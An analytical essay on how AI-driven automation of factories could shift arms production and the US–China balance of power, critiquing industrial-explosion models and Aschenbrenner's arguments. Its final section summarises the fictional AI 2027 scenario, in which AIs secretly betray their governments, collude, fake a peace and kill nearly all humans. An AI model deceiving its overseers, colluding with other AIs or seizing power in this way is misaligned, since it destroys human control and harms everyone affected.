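# Robot manufacturing, arms production and competition between states during an AI transition

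## Why factories matter to the balance of power

The balance of power is the distribution of strength among states. Since the nineteenth century, much of that strength has come from factories. A state that can build more ships, shells and aircraft than its rival can replace its losses in a long war, and the rival has to consider that before starting one. This ability depends on industrial capacity, the amount of physical goods that a country's plants, machines, energy and workers can produce in a year. Workers are the slowest of these to add, because a government can get a new plant running in a few years, but a larger population takes a generation.

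An AI transition is the period in which AI takes over a large share of the work that people now do, first cognitive work and then physical work. If one happens, a state's workforce may no longer limit how many robots, factories and weapons the state can build. The United States and China have the most at stake.

Technology has changed the sources of national strength before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *National Power After AI* that over decades the Industrial Revolution made certain resources, and the industry to use them, central to national power. It expects that replacing human cognitive labour with machines may eventually matter on a similar scale. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* considers whether AI might widen the gap between countries as industrialisation did, when the first industrial nations pulled ahead of the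 rest, but does not reach a conclusion.

### The chain from parts to forces

Guided missiles, fighter radar and drone motors all depend on strong magnets made from rare earths, a group of 17 elements. China makes over 90 percent of those magnets, according to *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*, a progress report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The United States is short of rare-earth mines and processing plants, and of the engineers and skilled workers to run them.

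The next link in the supply chain is parts. The trade magazine Cutting Tool Engineering reports that more than 200,000 suppliers feed American defence production, and that officials have little idea where most of them make or buy their components. Many of these suppliers have no substitute. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) cites a study of 35 important munitions in which 98 percent of the critical components from the lower tiers of the supply chain had a single or sole source. When one such firm stops, every production line that uses its part stops too. The labour that limits parts production is that of machinists, who cut metal to fine tolerances.

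Machinists use machine tools, such as lathes, mills and presses, to make parts for other products, including robots and more machine tools. The machine tool industry is small and easy to overload. According to Wanek's *Arsenal in Transition* (2026), most American machine tools in 1940 came from about 200 firms that averaged fewer than 100 employees. When war orders arrived, the wait for a tool grew to between six and twelve months.

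Robots belong at the same point in the chain because they are also machines for making things. Most are industrial robots, which are programmable arms fixed in a factory. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that these arms have been more precise and stronger than human arms for over half a century. But they could not see or think, so specialists had to program every motion in advance, which was very expensive. A factory with robots therefore still needs people to set them up and to do the tasks that nobody has found worth programming.

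Expanding arms production also requires people to build and staff the factories. Around Camden, Arkansas, where several firms make rocket motors and guidance systems, contractors draw workers from three states and compete for them with lithium, timber, steel and food plants, according to NOTUS's *Trump's Plan to Surge U.S. Arms Production Has a Huge Problem*. American shipbuilders would need to hire 250,000 people over ten years to deliver the fleet the Trump administration wants. Some weapons also depend on skills that very few people have. Workers assemble the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, by hand, and most of those who knew how had retired by the time the Army reordered it in 2022.

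The last step is to turn weapons into usable forces, which requires crews, mechanics, transport, fuel and commanders. A missile in an Arkansas warehouse counts as output, but it cannot defend anything until people move it, maintain it and know where to aim it.

Labour shortages are only part of what limits arms production. In a survey of aerospace and defence executives by the consultancy PwC and the Aerospace Industries Association, reported by NOTUS, 74 percent named a shortage of skilled labour as a major constraint, but the executives ranked materials as their top challenge. Even if AI could run every lathe in America, missile production would still be held up by a shortage of magnets, at least until machines had also built the mines and refineries needed to supply them.

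### Stock, rate and growth

Arguments about military production often confuse three quantities. The stock is the number of weapons a state has now. The rate is the number it builds in a year. The growth is how quickly that rate is rising, conveniently measured as the time yearly output takes to double (the doubling time). Each year's stock is last year's stock plus the year's output, less whatever the state fires, loses or scraps.

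Arden and Borea are two invented states. Arden has 10,000 missiles and builds a steady 1,000 a year. Borea has 1,000 missiles and builds 500 in the first year, but its output doubles every year. Neither state fires or scraps any.

| End of year | Arden: built that year | Arden: stock | Borea: built that year | Borea: stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10,000 | – | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
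| 2 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 13,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 14,000 | 4,000 | 8,500 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 15,000 | 8,000 | 16,500 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 32,500 |

Which state is stronger depends on when the war comes. At the end of the second year, Arden has nearly five times as many missiles as Borea, and Borea's growth would not help it in a war that lasts a month. At the end of the sixth year, Borea has twice as many as Arden and is building them sixteen times as fast. The balance also depends heavily on how long Borea's output keeps doubling. If a parts shortage held its output at 2,000 after the third year, Borea would still build missiles twice as fast as Arden, but its stock would not pass Arden's until the twelfth year.

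The Tomahawk cruise missile shows the gap between stock and production rate. American forces used more than 1,000 of them in the Iran war, after taking delivery of 207 in the previous year, and manufacturers could build roughly 600 a year at present capacity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*. Replacing 1,000 missiles would take almost five years at the rate of delivery and under two at full capacity. Neither figure includes the wait for the first new missile. CSIS puts the manufacturing lead time for the war's main munitions at 25 to 51 months.

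Planned growth is modest by Borea's standard. The Pentagon wants capacity for its most advanced Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, to rise from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030. Even for this one favoured and well-funded product, capacity would take a little over two years to double if the plan holds.

Budgets are a poor guide to any of the three quantities. The White House's *Strengthening the United States' Defense Industrial Base* (2026) reports that, on official figures, the United States spent as much on defence in 2024 as the next nine countries together. But money buys more in China, and the same chapter cites an estimate that economic factors such as cheaper goods and labour could raise China's effective weapons procurement by about 60 percent.

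### Surge capacity, dual use and conversion

The defence industrial base is the set of firms, plants and suppliers that make a state's weapons and military equipment. Its surge capacity is the extra output it can reach within months when demand jumps, as in war. For each missile, Loidolt compares the number the maker could build with one eight-hour shift, five days a week, with the maximum its existing facilities allow. The difference is the surge capacity on paper.

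Using that room to raise output is harder. Loidolt tracked production of four American weapons after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Output of the PAC-3 MSE more than doubled in two years, that of the GMLRS guided rocket rose by 40 percent, and that of the Javelin anti-tank missile rose by only 14 percent. The Stinger did worst, as the United States had not bought one for 18 years and engineers had to redesign electronic parts that were no longer on the market before production could resume. The government had found money and signed contracts quickly in all four cases, so Loidolt attributes the differences to how much the Army had been buying before the war. Regular orders, he argues, keep suppliers in business and bring problems to light early. He acknowledges that four weapons are a small and non-random sample, but the mechanism is plausible and the Stinger case is hard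 to explain without it.

There is little idle capacity because it costs money to maintain. Mark Cancian, a defence analyst, explains in the Federal News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026) that after the Cold War the United States expected short regional conflicts and organised its arms industry to produce efficiently at peacetime levels. In the PwC survey, 85 percent of executives said they could meet a 25 percent rise in demand within 18 months, and 47 percent said they could meet a doubling. A third saw no way to meet three times current demand at all.

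A state that needs more than a surge must turn to dual-use civilian industry, meaning plants and goods that can also serve military purposes. According to Binder, humanoid robots, which are built roughly like people so they can work in places and with tools made for people, use much the same metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors as cars. Most of these go into drones as well. A country with large car and electronics industries therefore has a reserve of military production that does not appear in a count of its arms factories. The United States uses this reserve less than it once did. According to the White House chapter, firms with both civilian and defence business received about two-thirds of Pentagon spending on major weapons until the early 1990s. Today defence specialists receive 60 percent, and commercial firms outside aerospace and defence receive only 9 percent.

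Conversion also takes time, even for the best civilian industry in the world. American carmakers could build military trucks and jeeps in their existing plants, but tanks needed bigger, reinforced buildings and a different layout. Wanek finds that by October 1941 the government planned to put 62 percent of the carmakers' defence work into new plants. Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run took 17 months to build and more than a year after that to reach one aircraft an hour, going by the dates in Michiganology's *Arsenal of Democracy*. Some of the delay came from the carmakers' commercial reluctance to convert. Until Washington stopped car production early in 1942, they were selling well and said that little of their plant could be converted. By that July, about 95 percent of the industry was doing defence work.

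Wanek doubts that converted production lines alone could produce many of today's advanced weapons, which are far more complex and depend on global supply chains. He sees more promise in having civilian firms make simpler products, such as vehicles, small-calibre ammunition and commercial drones, or supply parts to established arms makers.

### What AI could change

The work AI could take over soonest is desk work, such as designing parts, finding a substitute for an obsolete chip, and writing the programs that control a machine tool. Arms production involves plenty of this work, but it rarely makes up most of the labour. When the US military changed the nose turret gun on the B-24 bomber in 1943, the change took Ford 53,456 hours of engineering and 208,271 hours of retooling, according to Wanek. An AI that did all the engineering would have saved about a fifth of those hours.

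AI could also direct people, so a recruit given expert instructions at every step might soon do work that now takes years to learn. Bollinger Shipyards in Mississippi already fits trade training that might traditionally take several years into a 14-week course. AI guidance might shorten the training further, though this is conjecture.

The large change would come if AI operated the machines itself. Binder starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. He reasons that such a system could also control a robot, because doing every remote job already requires real-time control and spatial reasoning. He adds that operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to perform surgery, so machines under competent control can do skilled physical work. Scott Thompson, who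 leads PwC's aerospace and defence practice, described welders and machinists to NOTUS as "AI-resilient", but he is probably talking about filling vacancies now, while Binder is describing the world after AGI.

In August 2026 Binder reported that AI systems were producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. The US government had briefly put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 because such models were so good at hacking. Binder, who expects AGI to transform the economy, still judged current systems "not close to AGI". Robots lag behind the software. Under AI control they can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is much easier than assembling a missile. Robot bodies are already cheap, at least in small sizes. The Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized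 humanoid for around $13,500.

### Four views of what would decide the outcome

People who take these possibilities seriously disagree about what would settle the competition between states.

- Fully automated production would decide it, because once robots and factories can build more robots and factories without human labour, output could grow so fast (an "industrial explosion") that an early starter outbuilds everyone else, whatever its population.
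- A lead in AI would decide it, because the state with the best AI could design better machines and weapons, run its plants better and so take the lead in industry too.
- The factories that exist today would decide it, because AI can only make things through plants, suppliers and skilled workers that are already there, and this favours China.
- None of these would decide it quickly, because firms and armies take decades to absorb a new technology, and power would shift gradually as they did.

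Much of the disagreement is about whether any real state could become Borea. That depends on how fast robot output can grow, and on whether whoever controls the magnets, gearboxes and machine tools can withhold them. Even if a state did become Borea, more hardware might not bring a matching gain in military strength. A real Arden would also respond, rather than continue to build 1,000 missiles a year. It could copy, buy or steal the technology, or attack while it was still ahead.

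## The view that automated production will decide which states are strong

Every industrial economy so far has needed people to run its machines. A country that builds a second car plant has to find a second workforce for it. Binder uses this to explain why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If robots could do the factory work, including making more robots, it would be worth investing far more of the output in new factories, which would then help build the next ones. Physical output would grow faster and faster, a process called the industrial explosion.

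Growth theory gives the idea some support. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, growth in world output sped up for as long as higher output led to more workers. That link broke in the late nineteenth century, when birth rates stopped rising with income, and growth in the leading economies became steady. Robots would restore the link. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the rise but might not be enough to cause it. On this view, a state needs AI that can do ordinary work, and machines for that AI to control, rather than AI that outdoes its best scientists.

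### The three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes the whole course of such an explosion. The research group Forethought published it as a rough note and warned that it was less confident than usual in the paper's methods and conclusions.

At the start, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that an AI could follow the job and give instructions, while other AI systems planned the work of whole plants. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of two for better individual workers, three for better-run firms, and two for office workers who move into manual jobs after AI replaces them. The gain comes only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

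The tenfold estimate is probably too high. Twice as many workers will not make twice as many shells on the same number of presses, and the best firms do well partly for reasons that AI cannot copy. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind his essay, uses data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50 percent more output from its inputs than the average plant. He thinks AI could close about a third of such gaps, which would raise the average firm's output by much less than a factor of three.

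In the second stage, autonomous robot factories replace human physical labour. Factories could together reproduce everything they contained by making parts for each other's machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it, doubling would take about a year, though elsewhere the note gives a looser "few years". The preferred method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturing added about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of plant and equipment, so it would need roughly two years to produce the value of that plant and equipment. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because they expect AI to run the plants much better than people do.

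The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at a very small scale. Small things are quicker to build than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so the note suggests that the machines could double theirs in days or weeks. It first called this an upper bound. In the forum discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson accepted a critic's point that engineers might do better than evolution, but he added that fruit flies may be too simple to rebuild an economy. All of this is speculation about machines that nobody has built. The argument about states doesn't depend on it, because even a doubling every year would upset the balance of power.

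The growth accelerates because makers learn as they produce. The note puts the number of doublings needed to halve costs at about three for the economy as a whole. If robots took half as much effort to make, their number would grow twice as fast. If robots double every year at first and costs halve with every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three eighteen months, and the next three nine months. After five and a quarter years, there are 512 times as many robots as at the start, compared with 38 times as many without the learning.

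Forethought gives a range of one to five doublings for each halving of cost, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that they have no trustworthy data for robots. They add that factories or infrastructure might get cheaper more slowly than robots and slow everything else down. The acceleration is therefore much less certain than the first yearly doublings.

### How Binder's model works

Binder leaves out learning. He calculates how fast an economy could reproduce itself if AGI had arrived but technology were otherwise unchanged and factories still used the methods of 2017.

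1. He starts with what each industry buys. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into input-output tables, a method that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries. The entry for aluminium, for example, records the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of metal.
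2. He adds the equipment and buildings that each industry holds, and the rate at which they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year and structures 2 to 4 percent.
3. He replaces the workers with robots and computing. In his central case a $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time employees, and a $425,000 share of a data centre does the thinking for 130.
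4. He sends all output back into production, with nothing left over for consumers.
5. He looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest, using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann.

The last step rests on a simple balance. Each year's output of a good, such as steel, has to cover the steel that other industries use up, the steel that replaces worn-out plant, and the steel that goes into new plant. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats this as a matrix problem, which in symbols is

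x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry, A the goods used up per dollar of output, D the replacement of worn-out capital, K the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, and g the growth rate. Only one value of g lets all the industries grow at the same rate, and it is the fastest growth the economy can sustain.

Binder estimates that output doubles in about 1.2 years if plants run at today's hours, and in under eleven months if they run day and night. If robots and computing are ten times as expensive, the doubling times rise to 2.1 and 1.5 years. When he also allows for construction delays and more expensive mining and energy, the round-the-clock economy doubles in 1.2 years. His essay summarizes these results as a doubling roughly every year, and in well under two years with construction delays.

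Robots make up only 1.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing mix, which is why their price matters so little. In that mix, construction rises from about 5 percent of the economy to 20 percent, and machinery from 1 percent to 17 percent.

Estimates for other industrial countries are similar. Using coarser data, Binder finds doubling times from about one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany. He could not find reliable Chinese data, but in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion* he says he would expect China to grow somewhat faster because its production uses more labour and less machinery. If the maximum growth rate is similar everywhere, the differences between states would come from when they start, how much industry they start with and how much output they reinvest.

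The 2017 methods are also a poor fit for an economy with cheap robot labour. It could do without offices and drivers' cabs, build machines that need not last decades, and return to older methods that used more labour and less equipment. Binder estimates that these changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, though he calls them a "grab bag" and is unsure about most of them. Construction time also matters more at that speed, because an economy that doubles in six months loses a whole doubling if it has to wait six months for a factory.

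Binder's and Forethought's estimates are not fully independent. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting the comparison of factory output with factory cost, and Davidson commented on drafts of Binder's series. Their agreement on about a year is good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but little evidence for the assumptions they share.

### What a robot earns

Binder uses a simpler calculation to show why investors would pay for all this. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and can replace one human worker who costs $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it replaces $5,040 of labour in a 168-hour week, so it pays for itself in six weeks.

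The price is a forecast. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and at $300,000 the same robot would take 60 weeks to earn back its price. The $30 wage would not last once millions of such robots were competing with one another, because an hour of their work would sell for far less. The calculation shows why the first robots would find buyers, but it is little help in estimating how quickly the millionth would pay for itself.

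A short payback time does not mean robots could double in six weeks. In a similar calculation, Davidson and Hadshar find that a $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the factory will go on making robots for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, somebody has to build the new factories within that year and bear their whole cost at once. Forethought therefore lengthens the five months to between one and two years, then shortens it again because AI would make some human planning and design unnecessary.

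### How much depends on reinvestment

The main trade-off in Binder's model survives in an economy that makes only one good, a machine that can make more of itself:

growth per year = (share of output reinvested ÷ capital per unit of yearly output) − wear

Suppose, for illustration, that making one machine a year takes 1.3 machines and that 8 percent of machines wear out each year. If the economy reinvests everything, its growth rate is 1 ÷ 1.3 − 0.08, or about 0.69 a year. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, or about one year.

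| Share of output reinvested | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 1.0 years |
| 50% | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 0.07 | 9.4 years |

Halving reinvestment more than doubles the doubling time, because replacing worn-out machines takes the first tenth of output however much is reinvested. Binder gets a shorter doubling time, 20 months, for an economy that reinvests half its output. He appears to halve the growth rate, which is equivalent to replacing worn-out machines first and then reinvesting half of what is left. That method would give two years in the one-good economy. The rest of the difference arises because Binder's economy grows faster, doubling in about ten months at full reinvestment.

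The bottom row is close to how rich countries behave now. In the forum discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson conceded that his estimate assumed full reinvestment, and that robots would double five times more slowly if people went on consuming 80 percent of output. The one-good economy slows even more. A forecast of yearly doubling therefore depends partly on a political decision to put most of the output into machines.

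Binder expects rivalry between states to decide how much they reinvest. If two countries start level and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the production of the second after two years. A government that feared its neighbour would not want to reinvest less than its neighbour did. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* wondered who would buy all the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Another reader answered that an arms race has no natural limit. This is a good answer, and it means that competition between states would help cause the explosion as well as be changed by it. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian regimes would have a structural advantage. One reason could be that they find it easier to hold down consumption.

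### Starting from today's factories

No country has an economy built for growth yet. The United States makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few of the machine tools that a robot industry would need. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder imagines that full automation becomes possible tomorrow and works out the fastest way to turn the present economy into the fastest-growing one possible without reducing anyone's consumption.

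Machinery and metals double within months because the country makes so little of them now. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries, since it is already large and power stations are expensive. It takes about four years to double, then only about two more to double again. If half of output goes to investment and new capital takes half a year to come into use, electricity doubles in 4.3 years. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year if plants run day and night. Binder considers this broadly in line with Epoch AI's separate estimates of what suppliers could deliver.

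These times are closer to a minimum than a forecast. The model assumes a planner who knows the best way to invest every dollar and does so, while real investors would bid against one another for the same machine tools. Binder expects this to raise the price of physical goods at first and to draw more people into factories while the boom lasts. He notes that early construction would probably be slower than he assumes, but also that the economy may have shifted towards automation before AGI arrives. Even on his schedule, investors would scramble for equipment in the first few years after AGI and total output would rise only modestly, so states would fight a war in those years largely with what they could already build.

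### From output to power

If output did start to double every year or two, the military consequences would be large. Binder argues that full automation would remove the need for labour in arms production, so a shortage of shipbuilders or machinists would no longer matter. A state with an automated economy could then outproduce any state without one in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones. It would also need fewer soldiers as machines took over more of the fighting.

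Population would then no longer limit military power. Binder thinks many countries have the raw materials for an enormous industrial base, so a state with few people could have far more firepower than a populous one.

But he is comparing a small state that has automated with a large one that has not. Suppose a small state has a sixtieth of its rival's industrial output. If its output doubles every year while the rival's stays flat, it catches up in about six years. If the rival automates at the same time and grows at the same rate, the small state stays at a sixtieth, and it will probably run short of land and power first. Automation would help a small state that moved early against a large one that delayed. If both automated, the state that began with more industry would keep its advantage, as would one that started automating earlier.

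The same change would affect politics inside states. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder believes this need has helped keep governments accountable. Citizens who supplied neither taxes nor military service would lose that leverage. He notes that governments that live on oil revenue can ignore their people and often do, and warns that full automation could put every state in the same position.

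The mechanism is plausible, but governments can be accountable for other reasons. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Much would depend on who owned the machines. A government that taxed a thousand robot companies would have to bargain with their owners, while a government that owned the factories and commanded the drones would hardly have to bargain with anyone. It might also go to war more readily, because it would not have to ask its citizens to fight. Binder does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his premises.

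### Objections and how well Binder answers them

The whole argument assumes AI that can do nearly all physical work. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, fairly objected that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but only because full automation may never happen.

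Raw materials are the most obvious obstacle for an economy that keeps doubling, but Binder argues that the earth has enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, and that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would barely slow growth. The technical series supports this metal by metal. Copper has the tightest supply of the bulk metals. In an economy ten times the present size, each tonne would need about 3.3 times as much mining equipment, but aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil, however, would run short, and the economy would have to switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power. At today's costs, the doubling time would then be closer to two years than one. This may be optimistic, because the solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed was far too little after a reader of the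 series objected.

His answer is convincing for the world as a whole but much weaker for a single state, which may be unable to get the minerals it needs. The model leaves out the possibility that a foreign supplier will refuse to sell. For example, the magnets in high-temperature motors need dysprosium, a rare earth that comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, motors can use ferrite magnets instead, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

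Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder answers that people freed from all the other tasks could do them. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, Binder argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. The arithmetic is right if workers are interchangeable, but they often are not. Unemployed accountants, for example, could not have replaced the retired workers who knew how to assemble the Stinger missile. A remaining task that takes years to learn could hold up production from the start. Binder gives no evidence that AI would learn such tasks in time.

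*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the general case for this kind of limit. It argues, from a preliminary analysis of past American growth, that "weak links" would restrain a growth explosion. These are essential production tasks that improve slowly and so hold back the output of everything around them. Even so, twentyfold growth is more than four doublings. If Binder were right about that growth but wrong about everything after it, the first state to reach it would still have changed the balance of power.

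Advanced chips could be such a link. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chip production might be the main bottleneck because it is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the necessary capital to be the main bottleneck, but acknowledged that he had not studied them in detail and that his tables might hide the problem inside a larger industry. His reply has the same flaw as his point about mining. An input's share of total cost shows how much a price rise would hurt, but not how long it would take to double production.

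Binder expects regulation to slow the robots down but not to stop them. He argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be enormously profitable, so "someone would say yes." If one American state banned it, the neighbouring states would take the business, and if the United States gave it up, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. This argument is strong against a permanent worldwide ban but weaker against restrictions by the few countries that make the essential chips and parts, because it depends on newcomers being able to buy them.

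Binder's treatment of delay is the weakest part of the case. He says that if firms took a few years to adopt AGI, this would be "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Such a delay may matter little to when an explosion happens, but it matters a great deal to who wins. By his own figures, a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. A state that spent those two years on permits, lawsuits and retraining while its rival built factories would fall behind by that much.

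## The view that the leader in AI will also lead in industry and arms

Even a short head start in automation may be worth a lot, and on the second view, the state with the best AI will get it. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes bottlenecks that slow AI research, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow the use of AI in the economy, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory.

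A company can copy a better model onto all its chips in days, while a better factory takes years to build. If the limits on software progress ease before those on manufacturing, AI could therefore become far more capable than people while the world still had roughly today's robots and factories. The leader in AI would then use it to design weapons and run industry.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for this view in his 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness. He writes about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people. His argument has four steps.

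1. Superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night.
2. In military research, they could fit a century of progress into less than a decade.
3. A lead of one to three years in AI would therefore become a lead of decades in weapons.
4. Weapons that are decades ahead defeat older ones, even when the older ones are as numerous.

Aschenbrenner expects that once AI has solved robotics, growth will reach tens of percent a year and there will be enough robot factories to build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He also thinks it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but factory growth cannot explain why. If two otherwise equal economies grow at 30 percent a year, one with a three-month lead produces only 7 percent more than the other. Even if output doubles every year, the difference is 19 percent.

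So a state with a short lead has to win through better weapons or hacking. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences, before they are widely used, might be able to shut down a rival's forces by hacking. This part of his case depends least on industry.

### Does the Gulf War fit?

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to prepare its defenses, and the American-led coalition barely matched its numbers. Yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and 292 dead, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and 20,000 to 50,000 dead. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided munitions, better tank sights and early stealth aircraft.

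To apply this to AI, he has to convert a lead in AI into a lead in weapons. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a lead of two to three years in AI would equal the coalition's 20 to 30 years in weapons. To match that, a one-year lead would require research at 20 to 30 times the normal pace, and a three-month lead would require 80 to 120 times. His claim about months therefore assumes much faster research than his claim about years.

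The Gulf War is good evidence that better weapons can defeat equal numbers, but weaker evidence that a lead in research is enough, because the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. It also had far more industry behind it than Iraq, which imported most of its major weapons and was under an embargo. Because the coalition led in both technology and production, its victory cannot show whether a state with better designs would defeat a state with more factories.

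What counts in war is the age of the designs that forces actually have in their hands:

lead in the field = lead in design + rival's time to field a weapon − own time to field it

Suppose the leader is a year ahead in weapon design but takes three years to get a new design to its troops, while its rival takes eighteen months. The rival's troops will get each new design six months earlier. If both take three years, the leader keeps its full one-year lead. Slow factories might therefore refute Aschenbrenner, but only if they are slower than the rival's. This matters much less for hacking, because both sides can field new software almost immediately.

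### Robots and arms in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) tells a similar story month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with four others, including Alexander. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates AI research during 2027, with the Chinese company DeepCent a few months behind. The story then splits into a "slowdown" ending, in which OpenBrain pauses to make its AI safe, and a "race" ending, in which it carries on.

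In the slowdown ending, both governments open special economic zones in early 2028, where robot factories can operate without the usual red tape. AI designs new robots very quickly, and the delays come from buying equipment and transporting parts. The AI Futures Project starts from American production of about one million cars a month and estimates that converting a tenth of the car plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. The scenario's forecasters expect a million a month by the middle of the year. The Pentagon gets priority for the robots. By May the robot army is still much smaller than human armies, but its technology is much more advanced.

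In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the zones reach the same output a little later, producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Most of the new capacity is used to build more factories. The zones would double their output in about a year if they were cut off from the human economy, but they grow faster because they can buy what they need from outside.

Some of these figures are better supported than others. American plants make somewhat under a million vehicles a month, if light trucks count as cars. The estimate for the first 100,000 robots is based on a plant making one robot in place of each car. This is cautious by weight, since a car weighs far more than a humanoid. But a car plant mostly assembles parts that other firms make, and those firms don't make robot joints. The rise to a million a month is harder to justify. At one robot per car, it would take the whole American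 car industry, so OpenBrain would have to either convert the other nine-tenths of the plants or make ten robots with the capacity that used to make one car.

The total also counts driverless vehicles and specialised assembly equipment as robots, and many of the machines cannot move around. Producing a million humanoids a month would be much harder.

The AI Futures Project assumes that a million superintelligences could convert factories about five times as fast as people did in the Second World War, but says this is very uncertain. At that speed, Ford's Willow Run plant would have reached one aircraft an hour about six months after construction began, instead of two and a half years. The project also cites a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in a tenth of the usual time, but heavily discounts it.

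To estimate the doubling time, the project compares the weight of a factory with the weight of what it makes. It estimates that Tesla's Shanghai plant weighs well under a million tons and produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year. The comparison leaves out the steelworks, battery plants and mines that supply Tesla, though a robot economy would have to reproduce those too. Binder's input-output model includes them and still gives a doubling time of about a year, so it supports the figure better.

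The scenario's weapons depend less on mass production than its robot totals suggest. In notes to the race ending, the project lists five things that AI could give the American military within months. Two are hardware: a few thousand underwater drones to follow enemy nuclear submarines, and small explosive drones that spies could smuggle in and launch at bases and data centres. The other three are AI systems for analysing intelligence, commanding forces and spying, which need computing power but no arms factory.

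### China's industry in the two endings

China opens its own zones in both endings, and its AI runs the factories there. But the scenario gives little weight to China's initial lead in industry. In the race ending, it gives a figure of a million robots a month without dividing it between the two countries.

In the slowdown ending, the Chinese AI secretly betrays its government in July 2028. It makes a deal with the American AI, which gets the larger share because its side is more powerful. The two governments sign a treaty that hides the deal, and around 2030 AI systems help protesters overthrow the Chinese Communist Party. In the race ending, both countries are heavily armed by 2029. Their AIs then arrange a false peace and replace themselves with a joint successor, which kills almost everyone in 2030.

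Neither ending tests whether the better AI beats the larger industrial base, because the two countries never fight and the AIs settle the outcome between themselves. *A 2032 takeoff story* allows more time for industrial production to affect who leads. In one of its branches, AI that is already superhuman at coding is about 18 months from superintelligence, and China edges into the lead by making more robots and computing power and using AI more widely. Both scenarios are fiction, but they illustrate how an industrial power can do more the longer it takes to get from good AI to superintelligence.

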